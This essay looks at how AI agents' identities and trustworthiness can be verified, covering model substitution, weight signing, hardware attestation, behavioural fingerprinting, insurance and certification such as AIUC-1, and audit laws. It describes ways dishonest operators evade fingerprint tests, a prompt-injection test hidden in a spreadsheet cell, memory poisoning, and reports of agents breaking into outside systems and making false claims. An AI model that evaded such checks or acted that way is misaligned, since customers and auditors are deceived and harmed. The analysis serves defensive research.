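Suppose the honest data-cleaning agent has earned 300 good reviews and an auditor's certificate over a year of work. Its operator then runs short of money, replaces the model file with a stripped version of the same model, and restarts the agent. The agent still signs with the same key, and customers still see the same reviews and a valid certificate. Selling the identity through a registry such as ERC-8004 would have left a public record of the transfer, but replacing the file leaves none.

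*Who is the 'I' in AI?* finds that earlier proposals, including the one by Huang and colleagues, let an issuer vouch for an agent's model at registration but include no further check of the model while the agent works.

Sometimes even the operator doesn't know that the model has changed. Many agents send their requests to a company that runs the model for them, and that company may use a cheaper one instead. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this model substitution. For example, a provider could advertise a model with 70 billion parameters but answer with an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family.

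*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises two attempts to measure how common model substitution is. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from the genuine model's. A later survey of companies that resell leading models checked 24 services in detail, and 11 failed the identity check. The survey also found GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model, being sold as GPT-5.

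These figures are not a count of frauds, because tests that compare text may mistake a modified model for a different one. A provider can change a model's answers by adding its own hidden instructions or by compressing the model to save memory. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 services and found that 44% departed from the official message format of the model they offered, in some cases because the provider had added hidden instructions.

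### One key on fifty machines

Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone can copy a model's weights and run many instances at once, and that nobody can enforce a limit of one instance without tying the identity to hardware. A busy agent may need many copies for good reasons, and sharing a credential does no harm if they all run the certified model.

A shared credential also lets an operator hide a bad copy among good ones. Suppose an operator runs fifty copies under one key, and each does 100 jobs a month. Forty-nine are honest, and the other is a stripped agent that cheats every customer. If all 100 of its customers complain, and 5% of the other 4,900 complain by mistake, the shared identity receives 345 complaints about 5,000 jobs, or 6.9%. Yang and colleagues' reputation penalty starts at about 7.5%, so the operator would not be penalized.

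A separate ID for each copy would expose the cheat, but only if the operator registers every copy and uses the right ID for each job. An operator that controls all fifty machines can also route an auditor's requests to one that runs the claimed model.

### Signing the model file

The simplest remedy is for the developer to sign the file that contains the model.

1. The developer computes a hash of the finished file. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one weight, and nobody can practically construct a second file with the same code.
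2. The developer signs the hash together with the model's name and version.
3. The operator downloads the file, computes the hash again and checks it against the signed one.

A valid signature on the model file proves to the operator that it is the developer's unaltered release. The operator has to trust that the signing key belongs to the developer and that nobody has stolen it. Checking the signature takes little computation because it only requires reading the file once.

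A customer learns much less, because the data-cleaning agent can display the signed hash on its profile, but the customer can't see which file the operator's machine loads. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* acknowledges that nobody can check a registered hash against the running model, because developers of private models don't want to reveal the weights. An open-weight model's weights are public, but the customer still has no access to the machine. Otsuka and colleagues note that model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, also provide no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use matches the description.

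A hash also doesn't identify a particular agent. Both data-cleaning operators downloaded the same open-weight model, so both can truthfully claim to have a file with that hash. Signing is still worthwhile because any stronger check must compare the running model with an agreed hash.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation is meant to show what a machine has loaded, using signed evidence from a chip that protects its contents from the machine's owner.

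1. The chip's maker puts a secret key inside the chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the agent starts, the chip hashes the software it loads. That software then hashes the model file and the agent's standing instructions.
3. The customer sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. Because the number is new each time, the operator can't reuse an old report.
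4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those that an auditor has approved.

An operator could try to pass this check on one machine and do the work on another. To prevent that, the protected part of the chip creates an encryption key and includes the public half in its signed report. The customer encrypts the client list with that half, so only the attested machine can read it.

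The customer has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's security, even though the operator may have the chip in its own building and plenty of time to attack it. Someone also has to review the approved software, since a program that sent the client list to another machine would undo the protection.

The evidence covers only what the chip and its software measure. If the measured program loads its model from an unmeasured folder, the operator can replace the model and still pass the check. If the measurement leaves out the standing instructions, the operator can tell the certified model to make up a plausible number for every empty telephone field.

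Attestation also helps prevent machines from sharing a credential. A chip can create a signing key that never leaves it, so the operator can't copy that key to fifty machines. Each machine then builds its own record, and the stripped copy that cheats all 100 of its customers soon has a terrible record. Customers would still need to know that the fifty keys belong to one operator. Otherwise, the operator could retire the bad machine and keep using the rest.

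*Who is the 'I' in AI?* leaves secure hardware out of its design so that agents can run on any machine. If the design required such hardware, even an honest operator with an ordinary desktop computer would be unable to prove anything.

### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust a chip. The operator would attach a proof to each result showing that a model with a particular hash had produced it. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or rerunning the model.

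In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built a small agent that works this way on a test version of the Solana blockchain. He also used a fixed procedure to generate the agent's weights from its secret key, so a different key gives a different network.

At registration, the operator proves that the agent's public key and the hash of its weights both come from the same secret key. The blockchain stores the hash. At every later step, the operator must prove that it computed the agent's new state from the previous one using weights with that hash, and must sign the result. If an operator holds the right key but uses other weights, the hash won't match and the blockchain rejects the step.

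Suzuki tested this by submitting a step with substituted weights, and the program rejected it. He also submitted two steps from the same starting point, and the program accepted only one. Two copies with the same key therefore can't build separate histories on the blockchain. They could still do unrecorded work, so customers would have to refuse any result without a proof.

In the main trial, the agent completed 166 steps over 2.36 days, and the blockchain accepted every one. Each proof took about 39 seconds on a single graphics card. The registration proof took 48 seconds, but the operator needs it only once.

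The network was untrained and had 416 weights, with five inputs, sixteen internal values and five outputs. It was far too small to clean a spreadsheet. A language model such as gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion weights, almost 300 million times as many.

Part of the 39 seconds wouldn't grow with the network. Suzuki expects the rest to grow roughly in line with computation, and he names proving speed as the main obstacle to larger models. If only a hundredth of the 39 seconds grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving one step of a network with 120 billion weights would take about three and a half years, and a language model takes a step for every word or part of a word it writes. Proof systems designed for language models could be much faster, but this experiment doesn't show that they are fast enough to use while an agent works.

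A more basic limitation is that deriving the weights from the key produces random weights, whereas a useful model gets its weights from training. The check Suzuki uses at each later step could work for a trained model, because it only compares the weights with a stored hash. But every agent running the same trained model would share that hash, so each key would no longer correspond to its own network.

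The proof also depends on software and people. A one-time setup generated secret numbers that its organisers were supposed to destroy, and anyone who kept them could forge proofs. The programs that create and check the proofs must be free of serious errors. Anyone who steals the agent's key gains full control of its identity, and the design offers no way to recover it. The program blocked the attacks in the tests, but Suzuki wrote those attacks himself, so a determined outsider might still defeat it.

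For a network this small, he points out, it would take less work to publish the weights and let others repeat each step. That suggests a practical check for open-weight models. An auditor could rerun a sample of the agent's jobs on its own copy of the model and compare the results. The operator would have to hand over the exact inputs and settings, which might include a client's private data, and the auditor would have to allow for small differences in results between machines.

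### Recognising a model by its behaviour

Behavioural fingerprinting needs no special hardware. Models differ in speed, wording and habits, so a tester can compare an agent's behaviour with the claimed model's usual behaviour.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes tracking measurements such as an agent's response time and the share of requests it refuses. In its worked example, a trading agent's response time averages 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15, and the system raises an alarm if the time moves more than three standard deviations (45 milliseconds) from the average. A reading of 280 sets off the alarm, but 230 would not. The paper proves that this method catches any model swap that pushes a measurement past its limit, which is close to true by definition. It measures no error rates, and how many real swaps the method would catch is an open question. A slow internet connection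 could set off a false alarm.

A stripped model is the same size as the original, so its speed would hardly change. Its refusal rate probably would change, but an operator that reports its own figures can invent refusals. In the worked example, the alarm goes to the agent's owner, who is innocent. But the owner of the data-cleaning agent made the swap, so an alarm would have to reach its customers or its auditor to be useful.

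*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the text to test services that claim to run a particular open-weight model.

1. The tester sends 200 ordinary requests and collects the answers.
2. The tester runs its own copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising that model finds each answer. An answer full of words that the model would rarely choose is very surprising.
3. Each answer gets a score, z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.
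4. The tester adjusts one setting, the temperature, which controls how varied a model's word choices are, until the scores roughly cancel out. This removes most of the effect of a provider's own settings, which tend to shift all the answers together.
5. The tester counts the answers that still score above 3. Depending on the model and the type of request, more than five to eight of them in 200 means that the service fails.

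Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 services they considered honest. The false-alarm rate was 0.4% or lower for 22 of them and 6.9% at most. They then simulated a provider that answers a random 10% of requests with another model. The table shows how often 200 requests exposed the substitution when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from a different family | 100% | 100% |
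| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

A test costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor, so customers could repeat it often. It works well when the substitute is a very different model, but much less well when it is a closely related one. In the last row, the test detected none of the swaps in long answers, even with twice as many requests. Mei and colleagues didn't test a copy of the claimed model with its safeguards removed, which could be even more closely related to it than the previous release.

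Wang and colleagues fingerprint a model by the tools it chooses. They give it a simple task, such as sending an email, and several tools that would do the job equally well. Models have stable preferences among such tools, so the test compares how often the service being tested and the genuine model choose each one. It uses 1,000 requests, 50 for each of 20 tasks, and costs less than a dollar.

Wang and colleagues' test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models and never reported a difference when comparing a model with itself. They also added three versions of hidden instructions to five genuine models. Their test raised one false alarm in these 15 trials, or 7%, while two older text-based tests raised ten and eight. With only 15 trials, the new test's true rate could be well above or below 7%.

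The set included three Hermes models, each made by further training a different base model to change its conversational style. Each model's tool choices were closer to its own base's than to those of the other Hermes models, but the test could still distinguish it from its base. Removing a model's safeguards may leave a similar trace in its tool choices, or a fainter one if it takes less training.

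Dishonest providers can adapt to tests of which model they run. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger one's choices. It passed on the tasks it had trained on but failed on new ones, so testers need to keep some tasks secret. Mixing the two models was a better way to evade detection, and a service that sold GPT-4o-mini as GPT-4o went undetected once it answered half of the requests with the real GPT-4o.

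Mei and colleagues assume that a provider substitutes models at random, but the operator of a stripped agent can choose which model handles each request. It needs the stripped model only for jobs that the certified one would refuse. If 5% of its requests are unlawful, it can send the other 95% to the certified model. A tester who sends 200 ordinary requests will then receive all 200 answers from the certified model, and the service will pass as often as an honest one.

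An auditor can catch this operator only by asking for something the agent should refuse. For example, the auditor could pose as a customer and ask the agent to tidy up a client list that is obviously stolen. If the agent does it, the auditor has evidence of misconduct and no longer needs to know which model did the work.

Tests of this kind also assume that the auditor can send any input. A company that sells access to a model will accept a prompt that offers a choice of email tools, but an agent that takes only spreadsheets will not. The auditor may therefore need the operator's help, which gives the operator a chance to recognise the test.

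### A genuine model can still misbehave

Even a perfect proof of which model is running would leave dishonest agents with most of their advantage, because unmodified models also make false claims under competitive pressure, as they did in simulations by Yang and colleagues.

A well-known developer does not guarantee that an agent is trustworthy. In 2026, agents from leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. The owners of those systems could not have foreseen the break-ins from a credential that correctly named the model and its developer.

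Suzuki's proofs have the same limit. They show that the network processed its input correctly, not that the input was harmless. He cites a case in which pranksters "poisoned" an agent's memory by repeating a phrase until the agent echoed it. A proof of the agent's computation would have been valid throughout.

For this reason, Otsuka and colleagues define an agent's identity as a continuing relationship between what someone declares it to be and what others observe it doing. The two kinds of evidence can support each other. Suppose customers rate the data-cleaning agent, and each rating includes the attested hash of the model that did the job. If the operator switches to a stripped version, the hash changes. New customers can then see that the 300 good reviews were for another model, so those reviews no longer help the operator sell the stripped version's work.

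Honest operators also change models, often to fix faults. If every update wiped out an agent's reputation, operators would put off updates that their customers need. A marketplace could let an agent keep part of its reputation if an auditor has approved the new version, and reset it otherwise.

### Honest users of modified models

The strictest way to use these proofs would be to accept only hashes signed by a major developer. That would shut out agents stripped of their safeguards, but also a hospital that trained an open-weight model on its own records or a community that adapted one to its language. Changing a single weight produces a new hash, and no one can tell from the hash whether the change added medical vocabulary or removed a safeguard.

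Fingerprints tolerate more variation, but they can also penalise honest changes. One provider in the study by Mei and colleagues openly adds its own instructions to the model, and it failed 79% of the tests with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. Five providers of Gemma, another open-weight model, used heavily compressed weights, and some of them also handled settings differently. Their failure rates with long answers ranged from 2% to 53%. A market that treated each failure as fraud would punish providers that had hidden nothing.

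Supporters of certification can reply that an auditor could test the modified version and sign its hash. The hospital would submit its model, the auditor would check how it handles private data and unlawful requests, and attestation would then show customers that the hospital runs the version that passed. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* already allows for this, since its description of an agent includes a separate hash for changes made by further training. A popular adaptation would need only one test, because everyone who runs the same modified file could rely on the same certificate.

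The reply is convincing for widely used models that are rarely updated. It is weaker for a volunteer group that improves its model every week and can't pay for 52 audits a year. An auditor could charge less to retest small changes, but would first have to establish that their effects are small, because further training that alters few of the weights can still remove safeguards.

The choice of tests matters as much as their price. If the auditor of a data-cleaning model checks only how accurately it merges duplicates, a model stripped of its safeguards will pass. If the auditor fails every model that agrees to process a stolen client list, it will also fail one that fraud investigators use to find and warn the victims. The auditor could certify that model for use by verified investigators only, but would then have to check who the agent's customers are as well as which model it runs.

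## Credentials backed by insurance, deposits and audits

Some credentials come with a promise that a company or an insurer will pay for harm the agent causes, or that a deposit will cover it. Victims can collect from whoever made the promise even if the operator abandons the agent's name. A certificate showing only that a model was tested does not make the operator pay anything if the agent later leaks a client list.

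Identity binding gives those victims someone to sue, which helps them only if that person has money.

### Operators with little to lose

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell explained why people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care and do risky things too often. A court can take only what they own, so someone with $20,000 treats a $200,000 accident like a $20,000 one.

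Suppose a leak from a data-cleaning agent's server would do $200,000 of harm. If the operator keeps old files, the chance of a leak is 5% a year. Deleting them properly costs $3,000 a year and lowers the chance to 1%. That prevents $8,000 of expected harm a year, so the precaution is well worth its cost.

If the law makes operators pay for every leak, an operator with $200,000 saves $8,000 by deleting the files. An operator with $20,000 saves only 4% of $20,000, or $800, and is better off taking the risk. Deleting the files pays for itself only if the operator has at least $75,000 to lose. If the law instead holds only careless operators liable, that minimum falls to $60,000, because a careful operator then owes nothing even after a leak. Both minimums double if victims can trace only half of all leaks.

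An operator can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose by running the agent through a company that rents its machines, owns nothing and pays out its profits every month.

Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive if the insurer can observe the precaution. An insurer that covers the whole loss expects to pay $2,000 a year for a careful operator and $10,000 for a careless one. If it charges each operator its expected loss, even an operator with no assets saves $8,000 in premiums by spending $3,000 on deletion. If it can't tell the two apart, it charges both the same, and neither gains by being careful.

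The operator with $20,000 is unlikely to buy this insurance voluntarily, since going uninsured costs it only about $1,000 a year on average. A law, a marketplace or customers would have to require it.

A deposit also provides money to compensate victims. But an operator with no other assets would have to deposit $75,000 to make the precaution worthwhile, and few small businesses could spare that much. A careful operator could more easily afford insurance, at $2,000 a year plus the insurer's costs.

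### What AIUC-1 tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, combines insurance for agents with a certificate based on its own standard, AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) compares the plan to the work of car insurers, which developed crash-test standards, and of UL, a testing organisation for electrical appliances that grew out of the insurance industry. Rune Kvist, a founder of AIUC, pointed out that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars.

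AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six areas, according to ElevenLabs, a synthetic-voice company that holds the certificate and contributes to the standard. The areas are data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists among the requirements a system that flags high-risk outputs for a person to review. A third party must also test the agent at least every three months for harmful or deceptive output and for straying outside its task.

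An operator that wants the certificate goes through four stages.

1. It chooses which agent to certify.
2. AIUC's staff compare its policies, documents and safeguards with the standard, then help it fix any gaps. The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited.
3. The auditor collects evidence and writes a report, while AIUC tests the agent itself.
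4. The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

The technical tests are thousands of staged attempts to make the agent misbehave. For the data-cleaning agent, a tester might hide an instruction in a spreadsheet cell telling the agent to email the whole file to a stranger, and the agent fails if it sends the email. This attack is called prompt injection.

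An agent stripped of its safeguards would probably find this certificate harder to get than an agent ID, because some of the tests look for behaviour that safeguards prevent. But its operator could still get certified using a model with its safeguards intact, switch to the stripped one, and switch back for each quarterly test.

The operator also has a lot of control over what the certificate covers. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification decides what counts as one and which tools and data to include. He adds that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements. He advises buyers to find out which agent, model version and tools the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

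### What the insurance pays for

In February 2026, ElevenLabs became the first company to buy insurance based on AIUC-1. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the policy covers the actions of ElevenLabs' voice agents when customers use them, and the certification tests included more than 5,000 staged attacks. *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Kvist, lists two covered losses: data leaks and financial loss from hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). Established insurers back the policy.

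LRQA, another company that offers AIUC-1 services, names the software companies UiPath and Intercom as early adopters of the standard, though they may not have bought the insurance.

ElevenLabs is worth about $11 billion, so it is not judgment-proof. For a company like that, insurance mainly reassures cautious customers. Shavell's problem is most serious for small operators without assets, and they have little reason to pay for an audit and a policy unless their customers require both.

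The policy's two kinds of loss, data leaks and hallucinations, also include only some of the harm a dishonest data-cleaning agent does. A leaked client list counts as a data leak. An invented telephone number looks like a hallucination, but if the operator told the agent to invent it, the insurer could call it fraud, and liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing. If a criminal has the agent clean up a stolen client list, that customer has no loss to claim for.

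An insurer may also refuse to pay if the operator lied to get the policy, for example by certifying one model and running another. Victims could then sue only the operator, who may own nothing. Under Britain's compulsory car insurance rules, insurers must pay injured third parties in many cases where the driver lied to get the policy, and can then try to recover the money from the driver. A similar rule for agents would protect victims better, but insurers would raise their prices to cover dishonest operators.

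### Insurers that exclude AI

Many ordinary business policies never mentioned AI, so a company could argue that they covered harm its agent caused. Insurers have begun moving to exclude such harm. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, available from January 2026. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

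Insurers worry particularly about many customers suffering losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a $200,000 loss in a year. On average, it pays $2 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never face more than 20 of them, or $4 million, in one year. Now suppose all the agents run on the same model, and a faulty update makes them all fail together once in a hundred years on average. The insurer still pays an average of $2 million a year, but it pays $200 million in the year they fail.

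Other insurers sell separate AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI liability cover with Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025. An operator that loses AI cover under its ordinary policy has more reason to buy a specialist policy, and the specialist insurer can ask for tests before issuing it. But an operator whose customers never ask about insurance can go without AI cover.

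### What three new state laws require

Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits in 2026. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California's SB 813 creates a voluntary system of approved auditors, and its AB 1405 regulates the auditors.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
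|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Developers of the largest models | Approved auditors | Auditors who check compliance with state law |
| Does it require an audit? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| Main deadline | Audits start on 1 January 2028 | State sets the approval criteria by 1 January 2028 | Auditors must register from 1 January 2029 |
| May the audited company pay the auditor? | Yes, but not according to the result | Yes, at market rates and not according to the result | Yes, reasonable pay is not in itself a conflict |
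| Benefit to a company that does well | None stated | A court may consider the audit | None stated |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks and followed it. The developer must give the auditor unredacted copies of the relevant documents, then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

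A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company the rule covers, those sums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, and the act gives victims no new right to sue.

The Illinois act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to about $1 billion or more in damage. A leaked client list falls far below that threshold. An operator that removes the safeguards from a large open-weight model doesn't have to hire an auditor unless it also has more than $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), expects this law and similar ones in California and New York to act as a national standard, because the largest developers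 operate in all three states. That standard would still apply to developers, not to the businesses that run agents.

SB 813 could reach those businesses because its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), refers throughout to AI systems as well as models. In a lawsuit over harm from developing, modifying or using an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The operator of a data-cleaning agent could therefore present a good audit in court, but the leak's victim could still win by proving the operator was careless.

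Earlier versions of the bill offered much more, through three provisions that did not survive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as giving civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records an early provision that courts would presume a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. As late as June 2026, the bill would also have created an "advanced safety standard" to identify systems that go well beyond the legal minimum, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

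Immunity would have given developers a strong reason to get certified. Once certified, though, they would no longer have paid for the harm they caused, so they would have had less reason to prevent harm that the certifier didn't look for. A presumption of reasonable care is less extreme because victims can still overcome it. The enacted clause mostly preserves the incentive from liability, but it gives developers only a modest reason to seek an audit.

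### Whether a safer agent pays less

Insurance rewards safety if safer agents get lower premiums, but there appear to be no public figures showing that they do. To set premiums this way, an insurer would first have to measure the difference in risk between safe and unsafe agents, which would be hard if serious claims are rare.

Suppose 1% of certified agents and 2% of uncertified ones cause a claim each year. An insurer that wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level needs a year of records for about 2,300 agents of each kind. If claims are ten times rarer, it needs about 23,500 of each kind. By the time it has collected the data, many operators will have replaced the model, changed the instructions or added tools.

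An insurer that can't tell careful operators from careless ones may drive the careful ones away. In the earlier example, a careful operator costs $2,000 a year to insure and a careless one costs $10,000. With equal numbers of each, a single premium has to be at least $6,000. That is three times a careful operator's expected cost, so some careful operators leave. The average cost of insuring the rest is then higher, so the insurer has to raise the premium, and more careful operators leave.

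Supporters can reply that insurers don't have to wait for claims to judge an agent's risk. A crash test shows how a new car performs before anyone has an accident in it, and AIUC can similarly observe how one agent responds to thousands of attacks in a quarter. An insurer could charge more for an agent that often fails and refuse to cover the worst ones.

This would work if test results predict claims. Car insurers had decades of accident data to check such predictions against, but for agents the connection is still mostly a reasonable guess. The tests may predict leaks through prompt injection well, since they directly imitate the attack. They are less likely to predict whether an operator will later tell the agent to invent telephone numbers.

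An insurer can also reward individual precautions whose benefits are easier to establish. For example, it could offer a discount to operators that let an auditor confirm they delete client files, just as home insurers give discounts for burglar alarms. This would directly reward some of the checks that a dishonest operator skips to save money.

### When the audited company pays

All three state laws let a company choose and pay the auditor that examines it, and so does AIUC-1. Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous.

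AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, which features co-founder Rajiv Dattani, calls this having "skin in the game". However, TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers back the policy, so AIUC may share those losses with them. A smaller share would give AIUC less reason to be strict.

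Suppose, for illustration, that other insurers paid all the claims and AIUC earned only commission. On $10 million of premiums a year, it might receive a basic commission of 15%, plus another 5%, or $500,000, if losses stayed low. If a doubtful client wanted a policy with a $10,000 premium, accepting it would bring in $1,500 of basic commission. Refusing would be worthwhile if the client raised the chance of losing the $500,000 by more than 0.3 percentage points, or somewhat more if AIUC would also lose certification fees. AIUC would have good reason to refuse a client that might cause a very large loss, but much less reason to refuse one likely to cause several small ones.

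*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. The auditors became much more truthful, and the plants reduced their pollution.

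The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than an agent's honesty. But the experiment does show that auditors who gave inaccurate reports under one system could be much more accurate under another, and that the companies they audited responded.

California's AB 1405 addresses some of the same pressures but doesn't go as far. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors who check compliance with state law may not evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had a major role at the company in the matter under audit. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.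 Legislators dropped a rule from an earlier version that would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit.

The law covers only audits of controls that state law requires, so it wouldn't normally apply to an AIUC-1 certificate that a company gets to satisfy private customers. If it did apply, AIUC might have to stop helping clients fix problems before testing the result, because the law would bar it from testing controls it largely designed.

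Auditors may object that a central fund would be slow and bureaucratic, and that random assignment could send a company an auditor who doesn't understand its product. A marketplace could address much of this objection by keeping a list of qualified auditors and choosing one at random for each agent. Each certified operator would pay the same fee into the fund whether or not its agent passed, but small operators would need a lower fee than large ones, or the cost of certification would exclude many of them.

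### Agents that refuse to break the law

Insurance does little about illegal jobs that satisfy both buyer and seller. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that agents in high-stakes settings should refuse illegal actions, even when the people they work for request them. The law would impose duties on agents directly, without giving them the rights of a person. The paper uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that obeys its user regardless of the law.

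Their main concern is that government officials could use obedient agents to do things human employees would refuse to do. Government agencies could give sensitive jobs only to agents shown to follow core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even if other agents were cheaper or more capable. Because government is a large customer, this would give developers a reason to build agents that respect the law.

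One objection is that laws are often vague and sometimes conflict, so nobody can turn them all into precise rules. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that modern language models can already read and reason about laws, so programmers don't have to translate them into code. But a model can understand a law and still lack the facts needed to apply it. If a fraudster says he bought a stolen client list from a bankrupt company, the model may not be able to tell from the list that he is lying. An agent would turn away a lot of lawful business if it refused every uncertain case, but it would be easy to fool if it believed every explanation.

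A private marketplace could apply the same idea by admitting only agents that refuse obviously unlawful requests in tests. The stripped data-cleaning agent would fail if testers reached the model it really uses, and its operator would lose the marketplace's customers. Customers who want a stolen list cleaned could still hire the agent elsewhere, because they have no reason to ask for proof that it obeys the law.

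## When access outweighs the edge of a stripped agent

Credentials and reputation can change an operator's behavior only if they make a rule-following agent more profitable than a stripped one, and an argument from evolution suggests they won't.

### Why selection might favour agents with fewer rules

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will tend to spread selfish AI agents even if nobody sets out to build them. Natural selection can occur outside biology, wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three conditions because operators give them different goals and rules, developers build new versions from old ones, and companies copy whatever sells.

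Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told only to avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that helps it and nobody will notice, so he expects it generally to do better. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an agent spread at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it.

Suppose 1% of data-cleaning agents are stripped and each earns 30% more than a rule-following one. If the number of each kind grows every month in proportion to its profits, the stripped agents will be the majority after about 18 months.

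This assumes that having extra options never puts an agent at a disadvantage. They are a big disadvantage if customers can tell which agents would break the law and take their business elsewhere. Hendrycks himself gives the example of Internet Explorer, which lost its users after it became known as slow and insecure. But he also notes that merely appearing useful can help an agent spread, so what selection favours depends on what customers can find out.

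### Partners who can go elsewhere

Biologists have found animals in a similar position. Cleaner wrasse are small fish that eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but they would rather eat the clients' protective mucus, which harms the clients. In *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism* (2006), Bshary and Grutter found that clients spent more time near cleaners they had seen cooperating. Cleaners learned to feed more cooperatively when their behaviour affected whether other clients came to them.

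Theorists call this indirect reciprocity. An individual helps someone who may never return the favour, because a reputation for helping leads others to help it later. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out when indirect reciprocity can last.

In their simplest model, players meet in random pairs, and one of each pair can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. A player's reputation is good if it helped the last time it had the chance, and bad if it refused. Some players, called discriminators, help everyone except those they know to have a bad reputation. Others never help. A discriminator knows the reputation of any given partner with probability q. Cooperation can be stable only if

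q > c/b

A player who refuses to help saves c now but may lose a benefit of b later, though only if the next partner knows about the refusal. If q is the probability that the partner knows, the expected loss is roughly qb, and helping is worthwhile only when qb is greater than c.

Suppose proper address checking costs an agent $1 (c) and is worth $4 to the customer (b). Customers then need more than a 25% chance (q) of knowing the agent's reputation. Customers and agents also need to interact often enough for a bad reputation to matter, which takes more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds on average. That is three rounds if q is 50% but 11 if q is 30%. An operator that changes its agent's name every few jobs never completes that many rounds under one name.

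The model also requires enough players to act on reputations. If the share of discriminators falls below a threshold, the players who never help take over. Cooperation is also harder to sustain in larger groups. When about ten onlookers saw each interaction in the simulations, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50, and 18% of a population of 100. A market with hundreds of thousands of agents would need shared records, since few customers will have watched any particular agent at work.

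Even successful cooperation didn't last forever in the simulations. Once cheats were rare, players that helped everyone did as well as discriminators and could spread by chance. With fewer players checking reputations, the cheats came back. Customers who stop checking credentials because fraud has become rare could start the same cycle.

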